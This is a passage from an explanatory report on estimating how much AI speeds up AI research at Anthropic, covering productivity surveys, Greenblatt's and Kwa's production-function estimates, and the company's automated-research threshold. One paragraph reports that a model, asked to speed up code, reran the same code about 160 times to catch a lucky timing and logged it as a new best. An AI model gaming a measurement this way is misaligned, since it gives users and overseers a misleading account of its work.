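Progress would speed up as agents took over the last of the coding, whether or not they went on to automate the rest of research. Measurements from that period couldn't easily distinguish the two cases, which diverge only once there is no implementation left to automate. Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run, but the trends behind the estimates come from the years when agents were learning to code.

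Tadepalli's model also leaves out the most favourable case for AI direction-setting. If AI became much better than the best people at choosing experiments, the model would treat this only as higher efficiency on direction-setting tasks, whereas in the AI Futures Model better research taste multiplies the value of every experiment.

### Human labour among the other bottlenecks

Cunningham and colleagues list inputs whose shortage could weaken the effect of better AI on research. These are human labour, data, and the computing power for experiments, agents and training. Their example of why human labour is still needed is agents' "lack of taste".

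In their fullest model, better AI earns money that the company spends on chips and data, which partly relieves the shortages of both. Revenue doesn't add researchers in the model. Companies do hire more people, but good research judgement is harder to buy in bulk than chips, so human direction-setting could remain a bottleneck for longer than the others. Because AI can learn to do a person's job but can't replace chips, that bottleneck could also disappear suddenly.

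The paper also considers the case where AI improves only some of a model's algorithms. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing. The total can only halve, and progress slows again after what the paper calls a growth spurt. According to the paper, AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. A company that chooses projects based on what agents do well could use up the easier improvements first.

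Cunningham and colleagues base a rough calibration on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the company's staff became four times as productive over that period, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate, productivity rose by only 9% per point.

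That 9% is also a gain in labour alone. If labour is a third of the inputs and the Cobb-Douglas formula holds, research effort rose by about 3% a point. The paper suggests that the return per point has been rising, which is expected while agents are taking over new tasks. The return would fall again if direction-setting stayed human. With half the work human and σ = 0.5, labour can gain at most fourfold, and further points would add nothing beyond that.

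### Does direction-setting stay a fixed share of the work?

All these ceilings depend on a guess about what share of the work was direction-setting before AI. At σ = 0.5, a share of 0.7 gives a ceiling of 2, while a share of 0.3 gives 11. Easier implementation may also change how much direction-setting each discovery requires.

Researchers might choose ideas less carefully when they can test them quickly. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that when an idea takes an afternoon to test, many more ideas are "worth a look". Choosing less carefully works best when people are bad at judging ideas in advance, and there is some evidence that they are. In one study, more than a hundred researchers in language processing wrote and reviewed ideas without knowing which came from AI. They gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, according to *Modeling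 Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), participants then carried out both AI and human ideas. After execution, the overall rating of the AI ideas fell by 1.98 points and that of the human ideas by 0.63. Reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, which became clear only after the ideas were tested. But the human ideas' average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness hardly changed, so reviewers had judged those ideas fairly well on paper, at least on average. The study therefore also suggests that people could find it harder to choose among ideas when agents produce many plausible ones.

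Trying everything also has diminishing returns. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 30 random ideas is on average about 2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 900 is about 3.2 above. A Redwood Research post argued that AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value, and the same could happen with experiments.

When machines write the code, each human choice of direction might matter more. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb study work in which the quality of the output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. When machines take over some tasks, workers spend the freed time on the rest and do them better. In research, flawless implementation would make a good question more valuable. People would also have more time to think of one, unless extra experiments took up that time.

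New tools can also create new human tasks. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's example of particle physics, where computers transformed important parts of the work but people still do a large share of it. In AI research, supervising agents and checking their results are obvious candidates. If these tasks grow with the number of experiments, s rises as implementation gets cheaper, which lowers the ceiling.

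The share is hard to measure directly. Jones suggests using benchmarks such as PaperBench, in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, divided into 8,316 tasks that evaluators can grade separately. But in a replication, someone else has already chosen the question, so the benchmark covers almost none of the work of choosing research directions.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer because it covers the company's actual work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully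 autonomously.

These figures are hard to use in models that assign each task either to people or to machines, because the human share depends on what counts as automated. It is 100% if only fully autonomous work counts, and 74% if everything that Claude leads counts. Anthropic also weights tasks by the staff time they take, so a task that agents have already made quick counts for less than it would have before AI. As Tadepalli notes, Anthropic published only the totals, not the ratings for its 378 categories of task, so outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining human work is direction-setting.

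## Anthropic's fourfold productivity survey and what it implies for progress

In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed its research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, a model they had been using since late February. A typical answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Yet in the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic estimated that AI progress was going less than twice as fast as a result. It added that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain that staff had reported.

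Anthropic ran the poll informally on Slack, and its *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) gives the wording. Staff estimated their output over the past week as a multiple of what they would have produced without any AI models, counting only core projects that their team would have done either way. They could choose 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, or 20 and above. The 130 answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4.

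*When AI builds itself* instead gives the median as about 4. Since 4 was not one of the answer choices, the median could be exactly 4 only if the two middle answers were 3 and 5. The difference hardly matters, because Anthropic told respondents that a quick guess would do.

### Why a doubling matters to Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the policy, the company has to say whether its models have crossed certain thresholds, one of which concerns automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one.

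The worry is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic chose a doubling because it wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic could no longer treat the risk as inapplicable and would need to show that its safeguards were adequate, though crossing it wouldn't automatically rule out using the model.

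Only the speedup that comes from AI counts, since a company can also go faster by hiring people or buying chips. Anthropic therefore uses the overall pace of progress as a first check. If capabilities aren't improving faster than before, AI probably hasn't sped up progress. If they are improving faster, the company has to find out why.

Mythos Preview did not clearly pass this first check. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as earlier progress, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It called this finding its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to share, because the details are secret.

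Anthropic also argued that a faster trend up to Mythos Preview could reflect only help from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt replied in the Redwood Research post that this reasoning is backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative judgement in deciding that Mythos Preview was below the threshold. After weeks of daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic was less confident in this view than it had been for any earlier model. It reached the same verdict in May in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. It still put the later Mythos 5's ability at automated AI research well below that of its human engineers.

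### Strong execution, weaker judgement

The tests and anecdotes in the two April cards suggest that the gains came mostly from implementation. In one test, the model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Mythos Preview made the code more than 50 times as fast, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test's designers had already chosen the goal and the measure of success.

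In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

In a separate survey, 18 employees compared the model with a researcher or engineer at the lowest grade of technical staff. According to Anthropic, about 13 thought it could manage a day's work on its own, and about 12 thought it could carry out a well-scoped week-long task with some guidance. Only about 2 thought it understood the organisation's priorities as well as a junior employee would. Staff also said the model's weaknesses included taste and checking its own work.

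Outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depends on five insights. It found four, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, found two. Based on a simplified version of the task, the testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find the same four. But the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem was also unusually easy to automate because it was well defined and gave quick, clear feedback.

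A large number of experiments can easily overstate the research done, as another example shows. A user had asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After finishing the real work, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated the same code to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded one lucky result as a new best. A researcher with better judgement would have stopped much earlier and freed the chips for other work.

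### Greenblatt's conversion

If staff really produced four times as much, how much faster would AI progress go? Anthropic didn't publish its calculation. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt used a simple formula:

P = L^0.55 · K^0.45

P is the speed of software progress, L is serial labour acceleration, and K is experiment compute, each relative to what it would be without AI. The exponents sum to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of progress. The formula is Cobb-Douglas, which Greenblatt considers a reasonable approximation as long as neither input grows more than about thirtyfold.

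AI gives the company no extra chips, so K stays at 1. Fourfold labour then makes software progress 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software and the other third to larger training runs, which continue at their old pace. Overall progress therefore speeds up by

A = (2/3)·P + 1/3

which is about 1.75. For overall progress to double, software progress has to go 2.5 times as fast, and that takes a labour acceleration of about 5.3. If software accounted for only half of progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in *AI 2027*, doubling would take about 7.4.

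Greenblatt also considers exponents on labour of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and they change the answer a lot. The table gives the speed of overall progress for each exponent. Three of its rows come from the earlier example, in which agents make coding 30 times faster and coding used to take half of the staff's time.

| Labour output | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
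| 1.94× (30× coding, σ = 0) | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.4× |
| 2.86× (30× coding, σ = 0.5) | 1.2× | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| 4× (Anthropic's poll) | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.1× |
| 5.48× (30× coding, σ = 1) | 1.4× | 2.0× | 2.5× |

If the exponent is 0.7, doubling the pace of progress would take a 3.7-fold productivity gain, so a true fourfold gain would already put Anthropic past its threshold. If the exponent is 0.3, doubling the pace would take a 21-fold gain.

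Spending gives a rough check on the exponent. Under Cobb-Douglas, a company that spends its money well divides it between inputs in proportion to their exponents. Ho and Whitfill estimate that two thirds of OpenAI's research spending goes to compute, which would make the exponent on headcount half the one on compute. But Greenblatt's L measures speed, and in the AI Futures Model, making coders twice as fast helps as much as having four times as many. If the same is true of all researchers, the exponent on speed is twice the one on headcount, which makes it equal to the one on compute. The exponents on speed and compute have to add up to 1, so each is 0.5. That is close to Greenblatt's 0.55, but the check relies on an assumption from the AI Futures Model and on an estimate of OpenAI's spending rather than Anthropic's.

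In the thirtyfold example, overall progress speeds up by 1.3 to 2.0 times at Greenblatt's preferred exponent. The top figure is probably too high because it assumes σ = 1, where all of the extra output comes from running thirty times as many experiments on the same chips, with no more thinking. Greenblatt's exponent describes staff who speed up at everything, including the thinking that makes better use of each experiment. It fits the lower figures better because they depend less on extra experiments.

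### Five times or forty

Ten times the reported fourfold gain is a fortyfold gain, far more than the 5.3 that Greenblatt's formula requires or the roughly 8 that Greenblatt understood the AI Futures Project's model to need. Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's fourfold figure. The formula predicts that a fortyfold gain in labour would make overall progress more than five times as fast, but Greenblatt doesn't trust the formula for gains that large.

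An exponent of about 0.25 would reproduce Anthropic's claim. That is just below the range Greenblatt considers plausible, but within the range of about 0.1 to 0.35 for the exponent on labour in Kwa's simpler model. However, Kwa's model treats faster staff as equivalent to more staff. Anthropic may have done something similar, because it discusses doubling headcount and doubling productivity per person together, and expects either to fall far short of doubling progress.

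Another part of the gap could arise because Greenblatt's formula gives the rate of progress at one moment, while fitting two years of progress into one requires keeping up the pace for a whole year as improvements get harder to find.

Suppose software would normally become five times as efficient in a year, which is Kwa's starting rate, and improvements get harder to find as quickly as in the AI Futures Model. If software progress goes 2.5 times as fast all year, the company's software ends the year about 11 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Further improvements are then about twice as hard to find as they would have been. To keep up that pace, the company would need a labour acceleration of 5.3 at the start of the year and about 21 by the end. This rough calculation shows that Anthropic's figure and Greenblatt's could be much closer than they look.

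Greenblatt suggested another reading, that the 40 refers to a future poll answer rather than to true labour acceleration. If the poll greatly overstates the gain, its average would have to rise a long way before progress doubled. Greenblatt thought that was reasonable, but wanted Anthropic to say so, and to publish its model or let outsiders review it privately.

### Why Greenblatt's estimate was 1.55

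Greenblatt thought a true fourfold gain very unlikely, and in April 2026 estimated Anthropic's serial labour acceleration at about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Greenblatt had low confidence in both figures and described them as imprecise. They were based on conversations with Anthropic employees and on using the model. An earlier estimate in the same rough series put the gain from Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at 1.3. Greenblatt also believed that employees who understood the question and had thought about it in some detail would answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

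With a labour gain of 1.55, software progress goes about 1.27 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times. Anthropic would then be well below its threshold, as it had concluded, but for a different reason. Anthropic says its staff are much more productive but that progress barely depends on this, whereas Greenblatt thinks progress depends quite strongly on productivity and that the gain is small. The difference will matter as the models improve, because if Greenblatt is right on both points, a labour gain of around 5 would be enough to reach the threshold, at least briefly. A true gain of 4 would also have led Greenblatt to forecast automated research much sooner, mainly because it would mean that AI was already more capable than it seemed.

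In a comment on the Redwood Research post, a reader quoted a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that supports the lower figure. On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei guessed that coding models gave a total speedup of 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Greenblatt's figure of 1.3 for Opus 4.5 implies 16% faster software progress and 10% faster overall progress. Amodei didn't define the speedup, and staff didn't yet have Mythos Preview. Even so, going from there to the 75% faster progress that a true fourfold gain implies would have been a very large jump.

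Greenblatt's figure of 1.55 also falls within the range of median gains in value from METR's survey of technical workers, which covered roughly the same months. Anthropic's figure of 4 is closer to the gains in speed those workers reported.

### Why self-reports may run high

The wording of Anthropic's poll limits it to projects that the team would have done anyway. This avoids a common problem by leaving out tools and clean-up jobs that staff take on because AI has made them easy.

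Employees still had to imagine a week without AI, which is difficult. Anthropic noted that many had already moved to different kinds of work by the time of the poll, so they were comparing their week with one that would never have happened. The company said it was highly uncertain about the fourfold figure and did not expect quick reactions to such a question to be reliable.

Participation was voluntary, and Anthropic told people to skip the poll if they hadn't made meaningful use of the model. Both probably raised the average, since people who find a tool useful are more likely to use it a lot and to want to talk about it. The scale also started at no gain, so anyone AI had slowed down couldn't report it. That possibility is worth taking seriously because people in METR's earlier experiment greatly overestimated AI's effect on their task times.

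The timing may also have affected the answers, because staff responded within weeks of getting the model. One reader of the Redwood Research post had noticed that people who have just got a major new model tend to think of the tasks that used to take most of their time and now go quickly, and haven't yet noticed which tasks have become the new bottleneck.

Anthropic considers the survey somewhat useful for tracking changes over time, which requires only that respondents exaggerate by about the same amount each time. In an earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6, 16 employees reported a median productivity multiplier of 2 and a mean of 2.52. If the two surveys are comparable, the reported gain grew substantially in a few months. But the earlier survey was very small and may have used a different question, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend.

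In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expected the true productivity gain in March to have been somewhat below fourfold, but still found it plausible that many technical staff were doing their core work several times faster. It also cited the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain.

### How readers and Anthropic replied

The most substantial objection in the discussion was that a company's speedup is not the average of its employees' speedups. Suppose half the staff work 10 times faster and the other half 1.6 times faster. The geometric mean is 4. But if every project needs the same amount of work from both groups, and nobody changes jobs, the company finishes projects only 1.6 times as fast.

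Other readers answered that a company would move people and money to whatever was holding it back. In the example, moving staff from the fast group to the slow one would raise the speedup to about 2.8, still well below 4. One reader doubted that companies can reorganise as quickly as AI is now changing. Greenblatt agreed with the objection in general but didn't think it was the main reason the true figure was lower than 4.

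A commenter on Redwood Research's blog found a flaw in serial labour acceleration. Writing code by hand would still take a lot of time for people who worked four times faster without AI, so they would write less of it than people with agents do and spend more time on other things. A company of these faster workers would therefore produce different work from a company using agents, and anyone comparing the two has to judge which output is worth more.

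Some readers dismissed surveys altogether, and another asked whether any evidence would convince Greenblatt of a fourfold gain. Greenblatt pointed to other sources, such as conversations with staff, but still considered a careful survey one of the best available measures, particularly for models that the public can't use. Greenblatt wanted it to go to employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means and are interested in forecasting, even if that made the sample less representative. Their answers should be better considered, although people who follow AI forecasting may share the same assumptions. Greenblatt preferred that an outside group run the survey so that results could be compared between companies.

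Anthropic responded publicly mainly by publishing the survey question, the answer options and its own doubts in the Opus 4.7 card, and Greenblatt thanked the company for this. Another commenter on the blog said that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had named as one of his priorities for the year getting better data on how much AI speeds up the company's own research.

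## Kwa's estimate from eight times as much code

Anthropic's poll asked people to imagine a week without AI, but the company has also published a count of the code its staff produce. According to Anthropic, the average engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before the company had coding agents. (Staff merge code when they add it to the company's shared codebase, so many one-off scripts don't count.) The daily figure stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. The figure reached 2.5 times its old level by the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times by early 2026.

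In July 2026 Thomas Kwa used the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff get done. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what a researcher produces, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central figure. Kwa published the estimate as a METR note but marked it as a personal opinion because others at METR disagree.

### From lines of code to research output

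Suppose that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that a new line of code is as useful as an old one. Write M for the factor by which code output rose. In the Cobb-Douglas case, researchers spend as much time thinking as before, so research output rises by the factor

U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

U is a serial labour acceleration, the quantity that Greenblatt had put at 1.55 in April.

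Kwa keeps β, the share of time that coding took before AI, at 0.5 throughout, and the estimate depends heavily on this choice. The formula gives 3.5 if coding took 60% of the time, and exactly 2 if it took a third. Kwa's conclusion that output has more than doubled therefore holds only if coding took more than a third of the time.

An estimate of 2.83 is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's survey than it looks. In this example, researchers do eight times as much coding and the same amount of thinking. Doing all of that work by hand would take them 4.5 times as long, but the research is worth only 2.83 times as much. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys have this kind of time saving in mind. The March poll asked only about core projects to prevent this, but a researcher whose output had risen 2.83-fold could still honestly have answered 4 or 5.

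### Why the answer hardly depends on σ

Cobb-Douglas is only one possible assumption about how well extra code makes up for a shortage of thinking. If we know only the coding speedup, the answer depends heavily on σ. A thirtyfold speedup gives 2.86 times the output at σ = 0.5 and 15.5 times at σ = 2. Kwa's estimate avoids most of this problem because it starts from the amount of code written, which reflects both the coding speedup and how researchers shifted their time in response.

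Code output is coding speed multiplied by coding time. If coding goes g times as fast, and coding's share of the working day goes from β to s, then M = g·s/β. Researchers who divide their time in the most productive way choose

s = β·g^(σ−1) / U^(σ−1)

Substituting this for s gives

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Kwa sets M to 8 and solves this together with the CES formula for U.

| σ | Coding speedup, g | Share of time on coding now | Research output, U |
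|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

At σ = 0.5, extra code is not much use without extra thinking, so researchers move about two-thirds of their coding time to thinking. To produce eight times as much code in the remaining third, they must code 23.3 times as fast. Research output rises 2.75-fold. This matches the formula, since at this σ, M is the square root of g·U, and the square root of 23.3 × 2.75 is about 8.

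At σ = 2, code replaces thinking easily, and researchers spend 83% of their time on it. Because they code for longer, a speedup of only 4.8 explains the eightfold output. Here M = g²/U, and 4.8²/2.91 is again about 8. The first group has a much larger speedup than the second, but it is worth less per line, so the two groups end up within 6% of each other.

It is partly luck that they come out so close. For values of σ near 1, Kwa shows that

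change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β)·[(ln M)²/2 − ln M]·(σ − 1)

The two terms in the square brackets reflect opposing effects of raising σ. A higher σ makes any given coding speedup more valuable, which produces the squared term. It also means that researchers have moved time into coding, so the same amount of code implies a smaller speedup, which is why ln M is subtracted. The terms cancel when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. Anthropic's 8 is very close to that, so the bracket is only 0.08, and with β = 0.5, raising σ by 1 changes U by about 2%.

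The cancellation point is the same for every β, but the method gets less reliable as code output moves away from it. If Anthropic's staff were merging 20 times as much code as before, the estimate would range from 3.4 at σ = 0.5 to 6.0 at σ = 2. The multiple may be rising toward that level, since the eightfold figure is an average for the quarter and Kwa estimates that it would pass 10 by the end of June if the trend continued.

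### Could thinking be a strict bottleneck?

The eightfold rise is also evidence that σ is above 0. If σ were 0, as in Amdahl's law, then even if coding took no time, researchers could only move all their hours into thinking. That would double their thinking, so they could use only twice as much code. In general the limit is 1/(1 − β), so an eightfold rise would be possible only if coding had taken at least 87.5% of their time before AI.

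Values of σ slightly above 0 are possible but strange. At σ = 0.3, researchers would have to code 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds it reasonable to believe that the coding speedup is below 23 times and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which would put σ at 0.5 or above.

This argument is weaker than the one against 0, because it's no longer clear what counts as coding time. One Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code for about five months. If directing agents and reading their output counts as coding, 17% is surely too low, but if only hands-on work counts, 3.5% is no longer absurd. Anthropic could help by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

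The argument also assumes that researchers write code only when it is the best use of their time. Someone with good reasons to think that σ is low could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff write far more code than their research needs. The GitHub data from Demirer, Musolff and Yang give that view some support. Lines of code there rose 17-fold, for which Kwa's simple formula predicts 4.1 times the output, but software releases rose only 1.3-fold. Releases are an imperfect measure of value, but a large rise in code clearly can come with a small rise in finished work.

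### More lines for the same function

The simplest reason the estimate might be too high is that AI writes longer code than a person would for the same task. Such padding lowers the estimate less than proportionally, because the formula takes the square root of code output. If AI used two lines where a person would use one, real code output would be 4 times its old level and research output would still have doubled. The simple estimate would fall below 2 only if the padding were worse than that.

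The best experimental evidence comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. With AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected the task to take by hand. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and some of the extra code may have been for extra functionality.

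Kwa also compared how many lines of code ten of the developers in the same trial added with and without AI. Kwa's "sketchy central estimate" is that they added 1.83 times as many lines with AI, with a 95% interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 8 times as much code by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much real code, or 2.1 times the research output under the simple formula.

But the tools in that trial are more than a year older than the ones behind Anthropic's figure. Kwa argues that padding can't explain most of the rise in code output from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 8 times, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025 and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones before them. Anthropic also says that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

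A weakness in this argument, which Kwa admits, is that code may contain more padding when it is written faster. When agents produce more code than anyone has time to read, nobody cuts the useless parts. A fairly easy test would be to have a model delete as many lines as possible from samples of old and new code without changing what the code does, then compare how much of each remains.

Another option is to estimate effort instead of counting lines. Epoch AI studied the public repository for OpenAI's Codex coding agent by asking three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours. The method follows METR's January 2026 transcript study, which compared similar estimates with one employee's line counts. Lines of code explained about 46% of the daily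 variation in estimated effort, so they track effort only loosely. But METR checked its effort estimates against only 34 human estimates. The two typically differed by a factor of two to three, and most of METR's were too high.

### Code that nobody needed

Measuring effort instead of lines of code corrects for padding but doesn't show whether the work was worth doing. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people now diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

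The example Anthropic highlights has the same problem. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were evidently useful, but no company would have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, and they were maintenance rather than research. Kwa notes that the gain in research would be smaller if the rise in code came largely from people who don't do research.

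Code from these side jobs has a minimum value, because most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on them. If people choose their work sensibly, the code must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as the core code they could have written by hand in the time the side jobs would have taken without AI. The production function also already allows for some of the code being low-value, since under it eight times as much code yields far less than eight times as much research. Subtracting the low-value code therefore counts part of the discount twice. A further discount makes sense only if people produce more of this code than the production function already allows for.

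Kwa's more detailed model separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code, which AI probably speeds up less. Kwa assumes the two kinds are poor substitutes (an elasticity of 0.5) and that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. The results depend on how much coding time went to low-stakes code before AI.

| Low-stakes share of coding time | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Research output |
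|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4× | 2.1× | 2.33× |
| 50% | 22.6× | 2.8× | 2.49× |
| 30% | 44.9× | 3.6× | 2.66× |

In the middle row, researchers write eight times as many lines, but the code as a whole is worth only 6.2 times as much, and the square root of 6.2 is 2.49. The model is slightly inconsistent, because its formula for the value of code doesn't fit its assumption about how people divided their time before AI. Making the two agree changes the three results to 2.76, 2.49 and 2.40, which reverses their order but leaves the range nearly the same.

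Adding a plausible correction, the padding factor of 1.83, to this model of uneven speedups lowers Kwa's range to between 1.84 and 2.08, which puts "more than double" in doubt.

### Do researchers spend their time well?

The estimate is also too high if people write code for fun or to please the company. Kwa thinks this is a real possibility and expects the problem to get worse as coding gets faster.

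The 2025 trial shows how badly people can misjudge their own tools. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. They didn't have to use it on any task, but they mostly did, and 69% kept using the same AI code editor after the trial. Some said working with AI took less effort, which could be a good reason to keep using it but doesn't produce more research.

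Kwa attributes the misjudgement partly to inexperience with AI, which is hardly a problem at Anthropic. The trial only weakly supports this explanation. Developers who had used the editor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Tasks done by people with more than 50 hours did go faster, but there were too few to draw a firm conclusion. It matters more that the developers knew their projects extremely well, having worked on them for five years on average, and that the tools of early 2025 were unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

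Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks both results probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those in the trial said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand.

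Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part. Participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concludes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials that assign AI use by developer instead of by task.

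The follow-up's raw figures don't rule out the eightfold rise in code behind Kwa's estimate, because they come from tools older than those of mid-2026. Kwa also treats people's refusal to work without AI as evidence that they must be getting some benefit from it. That seems fair, though the people in the first trial also wanted to keep a tool that was slowing them down.

### How far the doubts could lower the estimate

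Nate Rush, who worked on the 2025 trial, commented on a draft of Kwa's note that a doubling was plausible but that Kwa had concluded too much from a single metric. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, real code output is closer to 2.5 times its old level, and Rush said the argument then no longer holds. In that case, the simple formula gives a research gain of about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's 1.55.

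For earlier quarters, the formula gives higher estimates than Greenblatt's, and the gap widens over time. Anthropic's 2.5-fold output in late 2025 implies a research gain of 1.6, compared with Greenblatt's rough figure of 1.3 at the time. The 5.8-fold output of early 2026 implies 2.4, compared with Greenblatt's 1.55 in April. To make the estimates match, one would have to divide the code output by 1.5 in the earlier quarter and 2.4 in the later one. Either a growing share of the new code is padding or of little use, or Greenblatt has underestimated how much the tools have improved.

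Two other problems seem less serious to Kwa. One is that AI might greatly speed up low-stakes code and nothing else, but hardly anybody at these companies still writes code by hand, which suggests that AI helps with most kinds. The other is that the average might have changed because different people are counted. Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who have contributed in the past twelve months, so the average would fall if salespeople started coding and rise if occasional contributors stopped.

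Some omissions make the estimate too low. It assumes that AI doesn't help with thinking, reading or writing. If AI made those activities even 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa's figure of 2.5 looks a little high to me for mid-2026, mostly because padding and low-value code can easily occur together, and either one alone would lower the estimate to about 2. A range of 1.6 to 2.8 covers the main disagreements about the quality of the code, but not the uncertainty about β, which could change the estimate about as much as padding does.

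### What the estimate implies for progress

Kwa's estimate concerns researchers, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, so they don't contradict each other. To convert a research gain into a pace of progress, Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Under this formula, a 2.83-fold research gain makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a gain of about 3.5-fold. Kwa thought Anthropic could reach that within a year or so.

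But this 3.5 is the gain needed to double software progress alone. Anthropic's threshold is for overall progress, which also includes the effect of larger training runs. Doubling overall progress requires a gain of 5.3, according to Greenblatt.

| Research output | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 2.83× | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| 3.5× | 2.0× | 1.7× |
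| 5.3× | 2.5× | 2.0× |

On either reading, Kwa's central estimate puts Anthropic below its threshold, as the company said in April. Kwa doesn't find this very reassuring, because the threshold covers only the speedup from AI. If Anthropic had eight times the compute in two years and a research gain of 3.5, the same formula would make research 5.1 times as fast as it is without either, but AI's contribution would have only just reached a doubling. That calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which would reduce the gain.

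Kwa thought data from inside Anthropic could settle at least some of the doubts about code quality. Outside researchers examined the company more closely that autumn for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

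## METR's assessment of Anthropic: progress at about twice its earlier rate

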